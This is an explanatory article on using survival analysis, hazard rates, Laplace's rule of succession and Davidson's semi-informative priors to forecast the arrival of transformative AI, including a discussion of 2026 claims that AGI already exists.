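# Hazard rates and survival models for the arrival of transformative AI

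## Treating the arrival of transformative AI as a time to an event

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of a civilisational shift, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Forecasters usually publish a median year or a list of probabilities by date for its arrival, but they can also express the same forecast as a hazard, which is the rate at which transformative AI arrives at a given moment if it has not arrived before. The concept comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as the death of a patient or the breakdown of a machine. Actuaries call the hazard the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate.

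Much of the disagreement over AI timelines concerns how the hazard rate changes over time. The simplest forecasts assume the rate is constant but unknown, and estimate it from how long researchers have tried without success. Other forecasters think the rate jumped when deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) took over the field in the 2010s, or that it will change again after about 2030. Two people who agree about the next five years can still disagree widely about 2060 because they expect different hazard rates in between.

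### Survival, density and hazard

Suppose the clock starts at the beginning of 2027 and transformative AI has not arrived by then. The survival probability S(t) is the probability that it still has not arrived t years later. S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. Most forecasters publish its complement, 1 − S(t), which is the probability that transformative AI arrives within t years.

The probability density f(t) measures how fast S(t) is falling at time t. Over a single year it is roughly the chance, judged from the start of 2027, that the event lands in that particular year. The hazard h(t) is the density divided by the survival probability:

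h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Dividing the density by S(t) gives the hazard, which is the chance per year of the event for someone who has reached time t without it. For example, a newborn is unlikely to die in the year after their hundredth birthday, because most people die sooner, so the density of human deaths at age 100 is low. But someone who has just turned 100 has a high chance of dying within the year, so the hazard at that age is high.

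To get from the hazard back to the survival probability, take a hazard of 2% a year and cut ten years into single years. Each year removes 2% of whatever survival probability is left, so the decade leaves 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.8171. Cutting the decade into 120 months, each with a twelfth of the yearly hazard, leaves 0.8186. As the steps get finer the product settles at 0.8187, which is e to the power of −0.2, and 0.2 is the yearly hazard times ten years. The same reasoning works when the hazard varies. Write H(t) for the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard added up from the start to time t (the integral of h). Then

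S(t) = exp(−H(t))

where exp(x) is e, about 2.718, to the power x.

At a constant hazard of 2% a year, transformative AI has an 18% probability of arriving within ten years. The half-life, the time it takes the survival probability to fall to one half, is ln 2 divided by 0.02, or about 35 years. For a clock started in 2027, it ends in 2061. The table applies the same hazard through the end of the century.

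| Years from the start of 2027 | Cumulative hazard | Survival probability | Probability that the event has happened | Density, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (end of 2027) | 0.02 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.96% |
| 10 (end of 2036) | 0.20 | 81.9% | 18.1% | 1.64% |
| 13 (end of 2039) | 0.26 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 1.54% |
| 34.7 (during 2061) | 0.69 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00% |
| 73 (end of 2099) | 1.46 | 23.2% | 76.8% | 0.46% |

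The cumulative hazard and the probability are almost equal over one year and still close over a decade. By 2100 they are far apart, because the cumulative hazard has passed 1, the maximum for a probability. The density falls with each row of the table even though the hazard is constant, so the most likely year of arrival is always the next one, although the average wait here is 50 years.

The survival probability at a given date depends only on the total hazard accumulated by then. A hazard of 4% a year for five years and zero for the next five gives the same 18% chance of arrival within ten years as a constant 2% a year. A single published probability for one date therefore determines the average hazard up to that date, but not how the hazard varies over time. A probability p of arrival within t years corresponds to an average hazard of −ln(1 − p)/t, so a 50% chance within ten years implies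 6.9% a year.

The survival probability need not fall to zero, because transformative AI may never arrive. If the chance that it never arrives is 10%, the survival probability levels off at 10% and the cumulative hazard at ln 10, about 2.3.

### A rate in the world and a degree of belief

Statisticians can measure the hazard of death at age 80 by counting the 80-year-olds alive at the start of a year and the number who die during it. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and there is no population of similar worlds to count, so "hazard" could mean two things here. It may mean a physical rate that depends on the number of researchers, their tools and the difficulty of the problem, and that exists whether or not anyone knows its value. Or it may mean a degree of belief, the probability that a well-informed person should assign to arrival in the coming year.

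Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses both a physical rate and a forecaster's probability. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do whatever a human mind can do. He starts by assuming that every year since 1956, the usual date for the founding of AI as a field, has carried the same unknown probability p of producing AGI, which is the physical rate. The forecaster holds a spread of beliefs about p, and the average of that spread is the probability to state for next year. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating an unknown rate from a run of trials, the average was 1 in 66 after 64 years without AGI. Davidson says his probabilities are "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

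The predictive hazard is the averaged rate, and it can fall while the physical rate stays constant, because the forecaster learns about the rate as time passes without the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is either 1% or 3% a year, with equal probability. The predictive hazard at the start is 2%. The chance of the event occurring within ten years is 26% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one, so if ten years pass without it, the forecaster should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 45%. The predictive hazard drops to 1.9%. After 73 years without the event, it is 1.4%. Judged from the start, the probability of arrival by 2100 is 70%, compared with 77% if the rate were known to be 2%.

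AGI's arrival may have no underlying physical rate to learn about. Perhaps the work that separates present software from AGI is a roughly fixed quantity that researchers are getting through at a steady pace, in which case nothing in the world resembles independent yearly trials. Davidson argues that his approach still holds, because the trials are only a device for producing a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and one can judge that distribution on its merits. The definitions above partly support him, because any smooth probability distribution over dates has a hazard, f(t)/S(t), whatever process lies behind it. A forecaster who gives such a distribution is therefore committed to yearly odds, even without having thought about them. The mathematics doesn't show whether a given distribution is reasonable. Davidson reserves some probability for the case in which AGI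 is impossible, with an initial weight of 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his low one.

### Whether the arrival has a date

Survival models assume that an event happens at a definite time. Death has a fairly definite time, but when transformative AI arrives depends on how arrival is defined, and the two most common definitions use different kinds of criteria.

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The philosopher Toby Ord instead forecasts transformative AI, with a median date of 2038, and defines it by its consequences. His threshold is civilisational change, and his examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.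 He chose this threshold because he wants a deadline for plans. Those that come to fruition before it can work as intended, and later ones will probably be heavily disrupted.

The two events could come in either order. AGI in Davidson's sense, which can do virtually any cognitive task, might exist for some years before firms and governments reorganised around it, and the rate of technological progress would not double until they did. Or a system that was excellent at research but poor at much else might double the rate of progress before AGI existed. The two events therefore have different hazards, and a forecaster who switches between the terms is forecasting a different event.

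Ord's threshold is also vague, as he admits. A reader objected that his examples differ greatly, and that people will argue for years over whether AI "could" take over, just as they have argued over AGI. Ord agreed that the examples might not occur together, but saw no precise substitute that would work. A forecast of the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs may depend on the last 1%, which humans might keep for reasons of legal responsibility, and forecasters would still have to work out how that year relates to the change that matters.

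Ord defends vague thresholds by comparing them to the edge of a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can talk sensibly about conditions inside and above the cloud, and they can pack ropes for the poor visibility. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens and later thins. No single step takes them into the cloud, yet they are certainly in it at some point and certainly above it later. The cloud stands for AGI, and the clear air above it for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Both concepts are useful for planning from a distance but much less useful near the boundary.

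A survival model gives a rough estimate of how much ambiguity about the arrival date affects a forecast. If reasonable people could date the same arrival up to three years earlier or later, then with a hazard of 2% a year, a ten-year forecast of 18% becomes a range from 13% (seven years) to 23% (thirteen years). This loss of precision is smaller than the disagreement about the hazard itself. The ambiguity matters far more when the transition may already be under way, because people may then disagree about whether transformative AI has already arrived.

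### Claims that AGI already exists

In 2026 a number of people said that AGI had already arrived. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in Nature in which four academics at its San Diego campus (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) argue that current large language models qualify. They judge the models, as one might judge a person, by three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation and literacy, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary discovery. They think the models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third. They do not require mastery of every task, since no individual has it, and they treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition.

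Company leaders have made the claim more loosely. In March Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI". Fridman had defined AGI as AI able to start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'* reports that Huang had in mind something like an app that becomes a sudden hit and then fades, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that Huang made the claim again in September, with less qualification, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold in September, and no generally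 accepted test exists. The society also reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line. These scores do not directly compare Astra with human workers, but they cast some doubt on whether it can do "virtually any cognitive task".

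The claims grew in November, when a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof, written with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, 2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). His examples, which also include household-level robotics, are relevant to Davidson's AGI only to the extent that driving and moving about count as cognitive tasks.

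Others who work on AI still place AGI in the future. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April he had said that AI still lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI, though he would set the bar somewhat higher than the Nature comment does.

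People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived disagree partly about what the machines can do, but largely about what "AGI" means. A system that matches one well-educated person across many subjects meets the San Diego definition. It fails Davidson's if there are many ordinary jobs it cannot do, or if using it for them costs ten times the human wage. Neither definition is wrong, but a hazard model can use only one at a time, and the event must not have happened yet, because the hazard is the rate at which an event occurs given that it has not already occurred. Anyone who accepts the San Diego definition can still use the model for transformative AI or for Davidson's AGI, but not for AGI as they define it.

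The definition must also stay the same over time. Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine with every advance to keep the two apart, and that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. If forecasters raise the bar each time a system clears it, they create part of the long record of failure themselves, and a low hazard estimated from that record means little. Davidson's 64 failures are evidence only about the kind of AI he defined, and no system built in those years came close to meeting his definition.

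A forecaster may reasonably be unsure whether AGI already exists, even under the stricter definition. The survival model does not cover this uncertainty, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately by examining the AI systems themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI will already exist at the start of 2027, and assumes a hazard of 2% a year if it does not. That hazard implies a 22.9% chance of arrival by the start of 2040, so the overall probability of AGI by then is 10% plus nine-tenths of 22.9%, or 31%.

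## Laplace's rule and its variants: a constant but unknown rate

A forecaster who knows only that researchers have tried to build AGI since 1956 and have not succeeded can still estimate a hazard rate. The oldest method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the late eighteenth century. In his best-known example, he took recorded history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule, and that the sunrise example drew more ridicule than perhaps anything else Laplace wrote. Forecasters still use the rule because it needs only a count of attempts and successes.

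### Deriving the rule

Suppose every year of research has the same probability p of producing AGI, whatever happened in earlier years, and the forecaster has no idea what p is. Laplace expressed this ignorance by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being the belief someone holds before seeing the evidence. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

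P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same calculation, the probability of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1), the probability of n failures, gives the probability of another failure after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of success in the next year is therefore 1/(n + 2). The forecaster would get the same result by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes.

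The same division works for longer periods. After n failures, the probability that the next m trials also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Davidson set n at 64 and looked 16 years ahead, to the end of 2036. The probability of no AGI in that time is 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then. He rejected this figure as too high.

### Years, months and the time-invariant rule

Using a year as the length of a trial is arbitrary for AI research, and the choice affects the answer. Under Laplace's rule with yearly trials, the founders of the field should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. With two-year trials the figure is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. The choice matters less as the years without AGI accumulate. After 64 such years, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 19.5% with two-year trials, 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly ones.

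Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how time is divided into trials, because each division implies a different prior. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate this with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years and want the probability of another decade without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Before seeing any data, the first gave a decade without an earthquake a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11, although both believed they were assuming nothing.

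Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the time unit by treating time as continuous. The event has an unknown constant rate λ per year, so the probability of t years without it is e^(−λt). They look for a prior on λ that stays the same whether λ is measured per month or per year. Only a prior proportional to 1/λ meets this condition, and it gives as much weight to rates between 0.1% and 1% as to rates between 1% and 10%. After S events in T years, the probability of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

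The formula breaks down when S is zero, as it is for AGI. It then gives a probability of 1 that the event never happens, because the prior puts unlimited weight on rates near zero and a record of pure failure does nothing to remove it. The authors repair this by adding one virtual success, an event that nobody observed. The belief about the rate after T years of failure then has the density T·e^(−λT), and averaging the survival probability over it gives

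S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

Dividing time into ever-shorter trials under Laplace's rule gives the same formula. So does a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to explanations with shorter computer programs. This agreement is reassuring, but the virtual success is still a substantive assumption because it makes very low rates unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also advise against using it to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back.

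Counting from the start of 1956, 71 years will have passed by the start of 2027. The survival probability is 71/84 at the start of 2040 and 71/144 at the start of 2100, so the chance of AGI is 15% by 2040 and 51% by 2100. The median wait is another 71 years, which ends in 2097. The wait has a 25% chance of lasting more than 213 years, and the tail is so long that the average wait is infinite.

Under this rule, the median wait always equals the time already spent. A forecaster using it at the start of 1966 would have given even odds of AGI by 1976. In 1976 the even-odds date would have been 1996, and in 1996 it would have been 2036.

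The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 by a different argument. He assumed that there is nothing special about the moment when someone observes a process, so the fraction of its total duration that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process that has lasted T years will last at least t more if that fraction is less than T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t). On this argument, there is a 50% chance that between 24 and 213 years remain in the wait for AGI.

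Gott's assumption is easy to challenge when the observer knows something about the process. Davidson imagines someone who sees a month-old building and guesses it will stand for about another month. Most buildings last far longer, and anyone who knows that should ignore the formula until the building is old.

### A constant rate with a falling forecast

The predictive hazard follows from the survival probability. Dividing the density T/(T + t)² by T/(T + t) leaves

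h(t) = 1/(T + t)

The estimated hazard rate is 1.41% a year at the start of 2027. If AGI has not arrived, it falls to 1.19% by the start of 2040 and 0.69% by the start of 2100. The derivation assumes that the true rate never changes, so only the forecaster's estimate of it falls, as in the earlier example with rates of 1% and 3%.

The table shows how that belief changes between the start of 2027 and the start of 2100 if AGI does not arrive in that time. It divides the possible true rates into four bands and gives the probability of each band at both dates.

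| True rate, per year | Probability at the start of 2027 | Probability at the start of 2100, if no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 21% | 25% |
| 1% to 2% | 25% | 18% |
| Above 2% | 24% | 6% |

A world with a rate of 3% in 2027 still has a rate of 3% in 2099, but a forecaster who reaches 2100 without AGI probably lives in a world with a lower rate.

The true rate would fall only if the world changed, for example if funding dried up or researchers used up the easier ideas. Suppose a second forecaster is certain that the true rate is 1/71 a year in 2027 and will decline as 1/(71 + t). This forecaster gives exactly the same probability of AGI by every date as someone who uses the time-invariant rule, so nobody could tell from a published forecast which of them had made it.

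They would react differently to new evidence. Suppose both learned that the rate in 2027 was 2% a year. The forecaster who believes in a constant rate would then expect 2% in every later year and put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 77%. The other would raise the starting rate but still expect the same proportional decline, and put the chance at 63%.

Uncertainty about the rate matters much more for distant dates than for near ones. If the rate were known to be 1/71 a year, the chance of AGI would be 17% by 2040 and 64% by 2100. With the rate unknown, the chances are 15% and 51%. The gap of 13 percentage points by 2100 arises entirely because the forecaster would lower the estimated rate with each further year without AGI.

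Some philosophers have objected to talk of an "unknown probability" such as p. Zabell shows that the rule does not need one. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined drawing balls from an urn that holds a fixed but unknown number of black and white ones, without putting any back. If every possible share of black balls is equally likely at the outset, and the first m balls are all black, the probability that the next one is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2). This is Laplace's rule again, although each ball simply has a colour and no hidden rate exists. (Two Swiss mathematicians, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same result in 1799.)

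The two versions agree because both make the draws exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how many successes and failures it contains but not on their order. This is a strong condition for AI research. A forecaster who thinks success is more likely in 2030 than it was in 1960, given what researchers now have to work with, does not regard the years as exchangeable and so has a reason to reject the rule even if no physical rate exists.

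### First-trial probability, virtual successes and start date

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, although people already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a year. This initial optimism also makes the later forecasts too high, because the rule lowers its estimate only in response to observed failures and ignores the doubts that were reasonable at the start.

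His replacement keeps the constant but unknown rate and lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The start date is when failures begin to count as evidence. The trial is the unit of effort, which can be a calendar year or a given increase in researchers or computing power. The first-trial probability, which he writes as 1/N, is the forecaster's estimate, before any attempt, of the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly the forecaster lowers the estimate as failures accumulate.

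In place of the uniform prior, he uses the wider family of beta distributions, which the last two inputs pin down. The forecaster acts as if there had already been v successes in vN trials. After n real failures there are v successes in vN + n trials, so the expected probability of success in the next trial is

E(p) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. Keeping v = 1 but setting the first-trial probability to 1/300 has the same effect as adding 298 years of failure to the record. After 71 real years without AGI, the forecaster's estimates therefore match those Laplace's rule would give after 369 years of failure.

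The table assumes yearly trials, with one virtual success and 71 failures by the start of 2027. Laplace's rule gives a 50% probability of transformative AI by 2100, rather than the 51% of the continuous version, because the trials here last a whole year.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance in 2099, if none before | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 0.69% | 15% | 50% |
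| 1/100 | 0.58% | 0.41% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.23% | 3.4% | 16% |
| 1/1000 | 0.093% | 0.087% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The predictive hazard still falls in every row, but it falls less when the first-trial probability is low. Seventy-one years of failure only slightly lower the estimate of someone who expected AGI to take centuries, but greatly lower the estimate of someone who gave even odds of success in the first year.

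The number of virtual successes, v, also controls how quickly the forecaster learns from failure. Starting from a yearly chance of 1/100, a forecaster with one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200 after 100 years of failure. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1/1100, and with ten, only to 1/110. As v grows without limit, the forecaster becomes certain of the rate and the predictive hazard stays constant. Davidson thinks the drop is too large with 0.1 and too small with ten. He argues that 50 years of failure is not very surprising at odds of 1/100 a year, yet with 0.1 it would already cut the estimate to 1/600. A century of failure has only about a 37% chance at those odds, so he thinks it should lower the estimate further than 1/110. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, mostly because the resulting updates look reasonable to him. The choice makes little difference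 to his forecasts for 2036, but with a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

The start date matters for a similar reason. Starting in 2000 discards most of the failures and raises the forecast, while starting earlier adds failures and lowers it. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year since then counts as a full trial, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls to about 0.2%. Davidson argues that ancient years should count for less because technology advanced so slowly. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to between 139 and 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by the end of 2036 is then about 3%, compared with 4.2% for a start in 1956.

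### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, but the record since 1956 does not determine it. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

| Reference class | Basis for the estimate | Implied first-trial probability | His view of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
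| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten such projects, of which fewer than 0.5 should succeed in a decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
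| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases in history, adjusted for the pace of progress | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The yearly rate at which mathematicians settle open ones | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The class he trusts most is also the most open to bias, because its 11 cases are all successes and leave out the fields that never reached their goal. In his cautious reading, he tries to correct for this by assuming a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort, which gives 1/300. The conjectures have the best data, collected by the research group AI Impacts, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

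The ambitious projects under way in 2020 provide a check on the method. If the same reasoning, applied to all of them, implied implausibly many world-changing inventions in the next decade, the first-trial probability must be too high. The test is sensible, but the count of ten projects and the expectation of fewer than 0.5 successes are both guesses.

Davidson settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. With yearly trials starting in 1956, his range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and 1/300 gives 4.2%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his work, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is far higher than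 his estimate.

### The forecast of 2021

His final estimates combine several versions of the model. The central estimate gives 30% of the initial weight to yearly trials, 30% to trials counted in researchers' work, 30% to trials counted in computing power, and 10% to AGI being impossible. The versions based on researchers' work and computing power give higher probabilities because both were growing quickly.

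| Estimate | First-trial probability (yearly trials) | AGI by the end of 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/1000 | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 1/300 | 8% | 20% |
| High | 1/100 | 18% | 35% |

The weights on the versions also change with the evidence, so a version that gave AGI a good chance of arriving before 2020 loses weight when AGI does not arrive. If a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, the lower one would have 61% of the weight by 2020. Similarly, an initial weight of 20% on AGI being impossible rises to 23% if the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300, and to 52% if it is 1/20. Davidson finds the jump to 52% implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid such high first-trial probabilities.

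These figures date from March 2021, and he meant them as a starting point for a forecast. He describes the forecaster as someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only the yearly inputs to AI research and that AGI does not yet exist. In 2021 he thought that what AI systems could do should lower the probability for the next few years, because those systems were still far from AGI. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should count those years as failures too, which cuts the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

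If AGI by his definition did not exist at the end of 2025, the central 2021 model now gives a 4.6% probability that it will arrive in the 11 years from 2026 to 2036. However, his reason for lowering the near-term figures has weakened. In 2021, AI systems obviously fell short of AGI, but in 2026 serious people disagree about whether they still do. The model cannot take this change into account because its isolated forecaster would not know about it.

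### Research is not a series of independent trials

Many readers object that research does not work like repeated throws of a die. Each year builds on the one before, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when computers were primitive and most of the necessary ideas did not exist. Yet in the model with yearly trials, 1957 is more likely to be the year AGI arrives than any later year.

Davidson accepts that the description is unrealistic but argues that it hardly affects his results. One fix is to start counting trials later, once success had become possible. Another is to assume that AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own unknown rate. The yearly chance of completing all of them then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He compares this model with the original by setting both to give the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years. With a first-trial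 probability of 1/300 in the original model, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% if AGI needs two achievements, and to 6.9% if it needs 100.

He gives a more general answer in Appendix 12 of the report. He treats the trials only as a way to produce a distribution over the effort that AGI will take, and asks whether a different distribution would change the forecast. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives in year n of the effort is roughly β/(β + n)², where β is N − 1, the number of virtual failures. He argues that the forecast for the years to 2036 depends on the height of this curve at the start, how quickly it falls at first, and how quickly it falls in the far future. Because his inputs can vary these three features widely, he expects that another reasonable curve, given the same beliefs about difficulty and the same record of failure, would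 change the forecast by less than a factor of two.

The numbers he reports mostly support this. If the curve did not fall, a first-trial probability of 1/300 would give 5.3% by the end of 2036 instead of 4.2%. At 1/100 the difference is larger (16% instead of 8.9%) and close to his limit. He admits that the argument is not conclusive and that he tried only a few alternatives.

The argument also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about how much of the work is done. In the model with several achievements, the forecaster knows only that at least one is still missing, so AGI might be a single step away. Suppose the forecaster knew that three independent achievements were still missing in 2020, after 64 years of attempts at each. Even with Laplace's very high first-trial probability of 1/2 for each, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 would be 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one were missing.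 By 2120 the chances would be 22% and 61%. Evidence about how many problems remain can matter far more than the choice of curve, and Davidson deliberately leaves such evidence out.

He names one exception to his factor of two, a model that gives 2020 to 2036 an unusually high or low probability. He thinks singling out those years would have been unreasonable in 1956, and few would disagree. But forecasters who believe deep learning changed the odds are using evidence from the 2010s.

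## Rates that jump at set dates, and other shapes a hazard can take

Laplace's rule and Davidson's replacement for it both assume that the true rate never changes. A forecaster who thinks that deep learning raised the odds of AGI, or that the odds will change again after about 2030, needs a hazard that differs between periods. The simplest such hazard jumps at a few chosen dates and stays constant in between.

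### The piecewise-constant hazard

Call each period with its own rate a regime, and the date that ends it a change date. Let h₁ be the hazard in the first regime and d₁ the number of years that the forecast spends in it, and number the later regimes in the same way up to J. The cumulative hazard is the sum of each rate times its years, so the survival probability is a product with one factor for each regime:

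S(t) = exp(−h₁d₁) × exp(−h₂d₂) × … × exp(−h_J d_J)

Each factor is the probability that AGI doesn't arrive during one regime, given that it hasn't arrived before that regime starts. With a hazard of 6% a year for six years and 1.5% a year for the next seven, the factors are 69.8% and 90.0%, so the survival probability after 13 years is 62.8%.

Statisticians call this the piecewise exponential model, because survival decays exponentially during each period of constant hazard. It comes from medical statistics, but accounts of its origin differ. *Bayesian Federated Inference for Survival Models* (2024) traces it to the 1970s work of Norman Breslow, who studied problems such as how to compare treatments for childhood leukaemia in a trial whose patients differ in age and blood count. *Semiparametric Modeling for Multivariate Survival Data via Copulas* (2022) credits Kalbfleisch and Prentice with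 proposing it in 1973. Friedman (1982), in *Piecewise Exponential Models for Survival Data with Covariates*, worked out its large-sample theory, including the case in which the true hazard is smooth and the steps only approximate it.

Medical researchers estimate the rate for each interval by dividing the number of deaths in it by the total time that all the patients lived during it (Zhou, *Exponential and Piecewise Exponential Distributions*). If 100 patients live a total of 94 years in the first year after an operation, and 12 of them die, the estimated hazard for that year is 12/94, or about 13%. AGI has not happened, so the same formula gives zero for every period since 1956, however the forecaster divides the years. The rates in a piecewise forecast of AGI must therefore come from another source, such as a prior, a comparison with other technologies or a judgement about current AI systems.

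The change dates raise a similar problem. Bender, Groll and Scheipl (2018), in *A generalized additive model approach to time-to-event analysis*, note that critics have often called the choice of dates arbitrary. Too few dates give a crude picture of the hazard, and too many make the estimate for each interval unstable. Medical statisticians can use data to choose the dates. The method in *Piecewise Constant Hazard Estimation with the Fused Lasso* (2024), for example, finds the steps without prior knowledge of where they lie. But it needs a record of many events, which AGI forecasters don't have.

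Medical statisticians also disagree about how to extend a hazard past the end of the data. The usual practice is to apply the last interval's hazard to the whole future. *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that Bagust and Beale recommended this in 2014, and that it proved controversial because it cannot use outside information about the long run. This problem is worse for a hazard model of AGI, since the last interval may cover most of the century.

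### Three profiles with the same chance by 2100

The three profiles below are invented to show the effect of the hazard's shape when the total stays the same. Each starts at the beginning of 2027.

- **Falling:** 6% a year to the end of 2032, then 1.5%.
- **Constant:** 1.87% a year throughout.
- **Rising:** 0.5% a year to the end of 2039, then 2.17%.

All three have a cumulative hazard of about 1.37 by the end of 2099, so each gives a 74.5% chance of AGI by 2100. The table shows how each spreads that chance over time.

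| Profile | Before 2030 | 2030s | 2040–2099 | 2100 or later | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 16.5% | 20.7% | 37.3% | 25.5% | 2055 |
| Constant | 5.5% | 16.1% | 52.9% | 25.5% | 2064 |
| Rising | 1.5% | 4.8% | 68.2% | 25.5% | 2068 |

The chance of AGI by 2040 is 37% under the falling profile and 6% under the rising one. The three forecasts are therefore very different for anyone making plans that mature in the 2030s, even though the medians are only 13 years apart.

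Even a table by decade doesn't show all of the difference. Under the falling profile, two-thirds of the probability for the 2030s lies in the first three years, before the hazard drops.

Moving a change date by one year changes the cumulative hazard by the difference between the rates before and after it, which is 0.045 for the falling profile. If that profile's drop came three years later, at the end of 2035, the chance of AGI by 2040 would rise from 37% to 45%, but the chance by 2100 would rise only from 74.5% to 78%. If the rising profile's increase came five years earlier, at the start of 2035, the chance by 2040 would rise from 6% to 14%.

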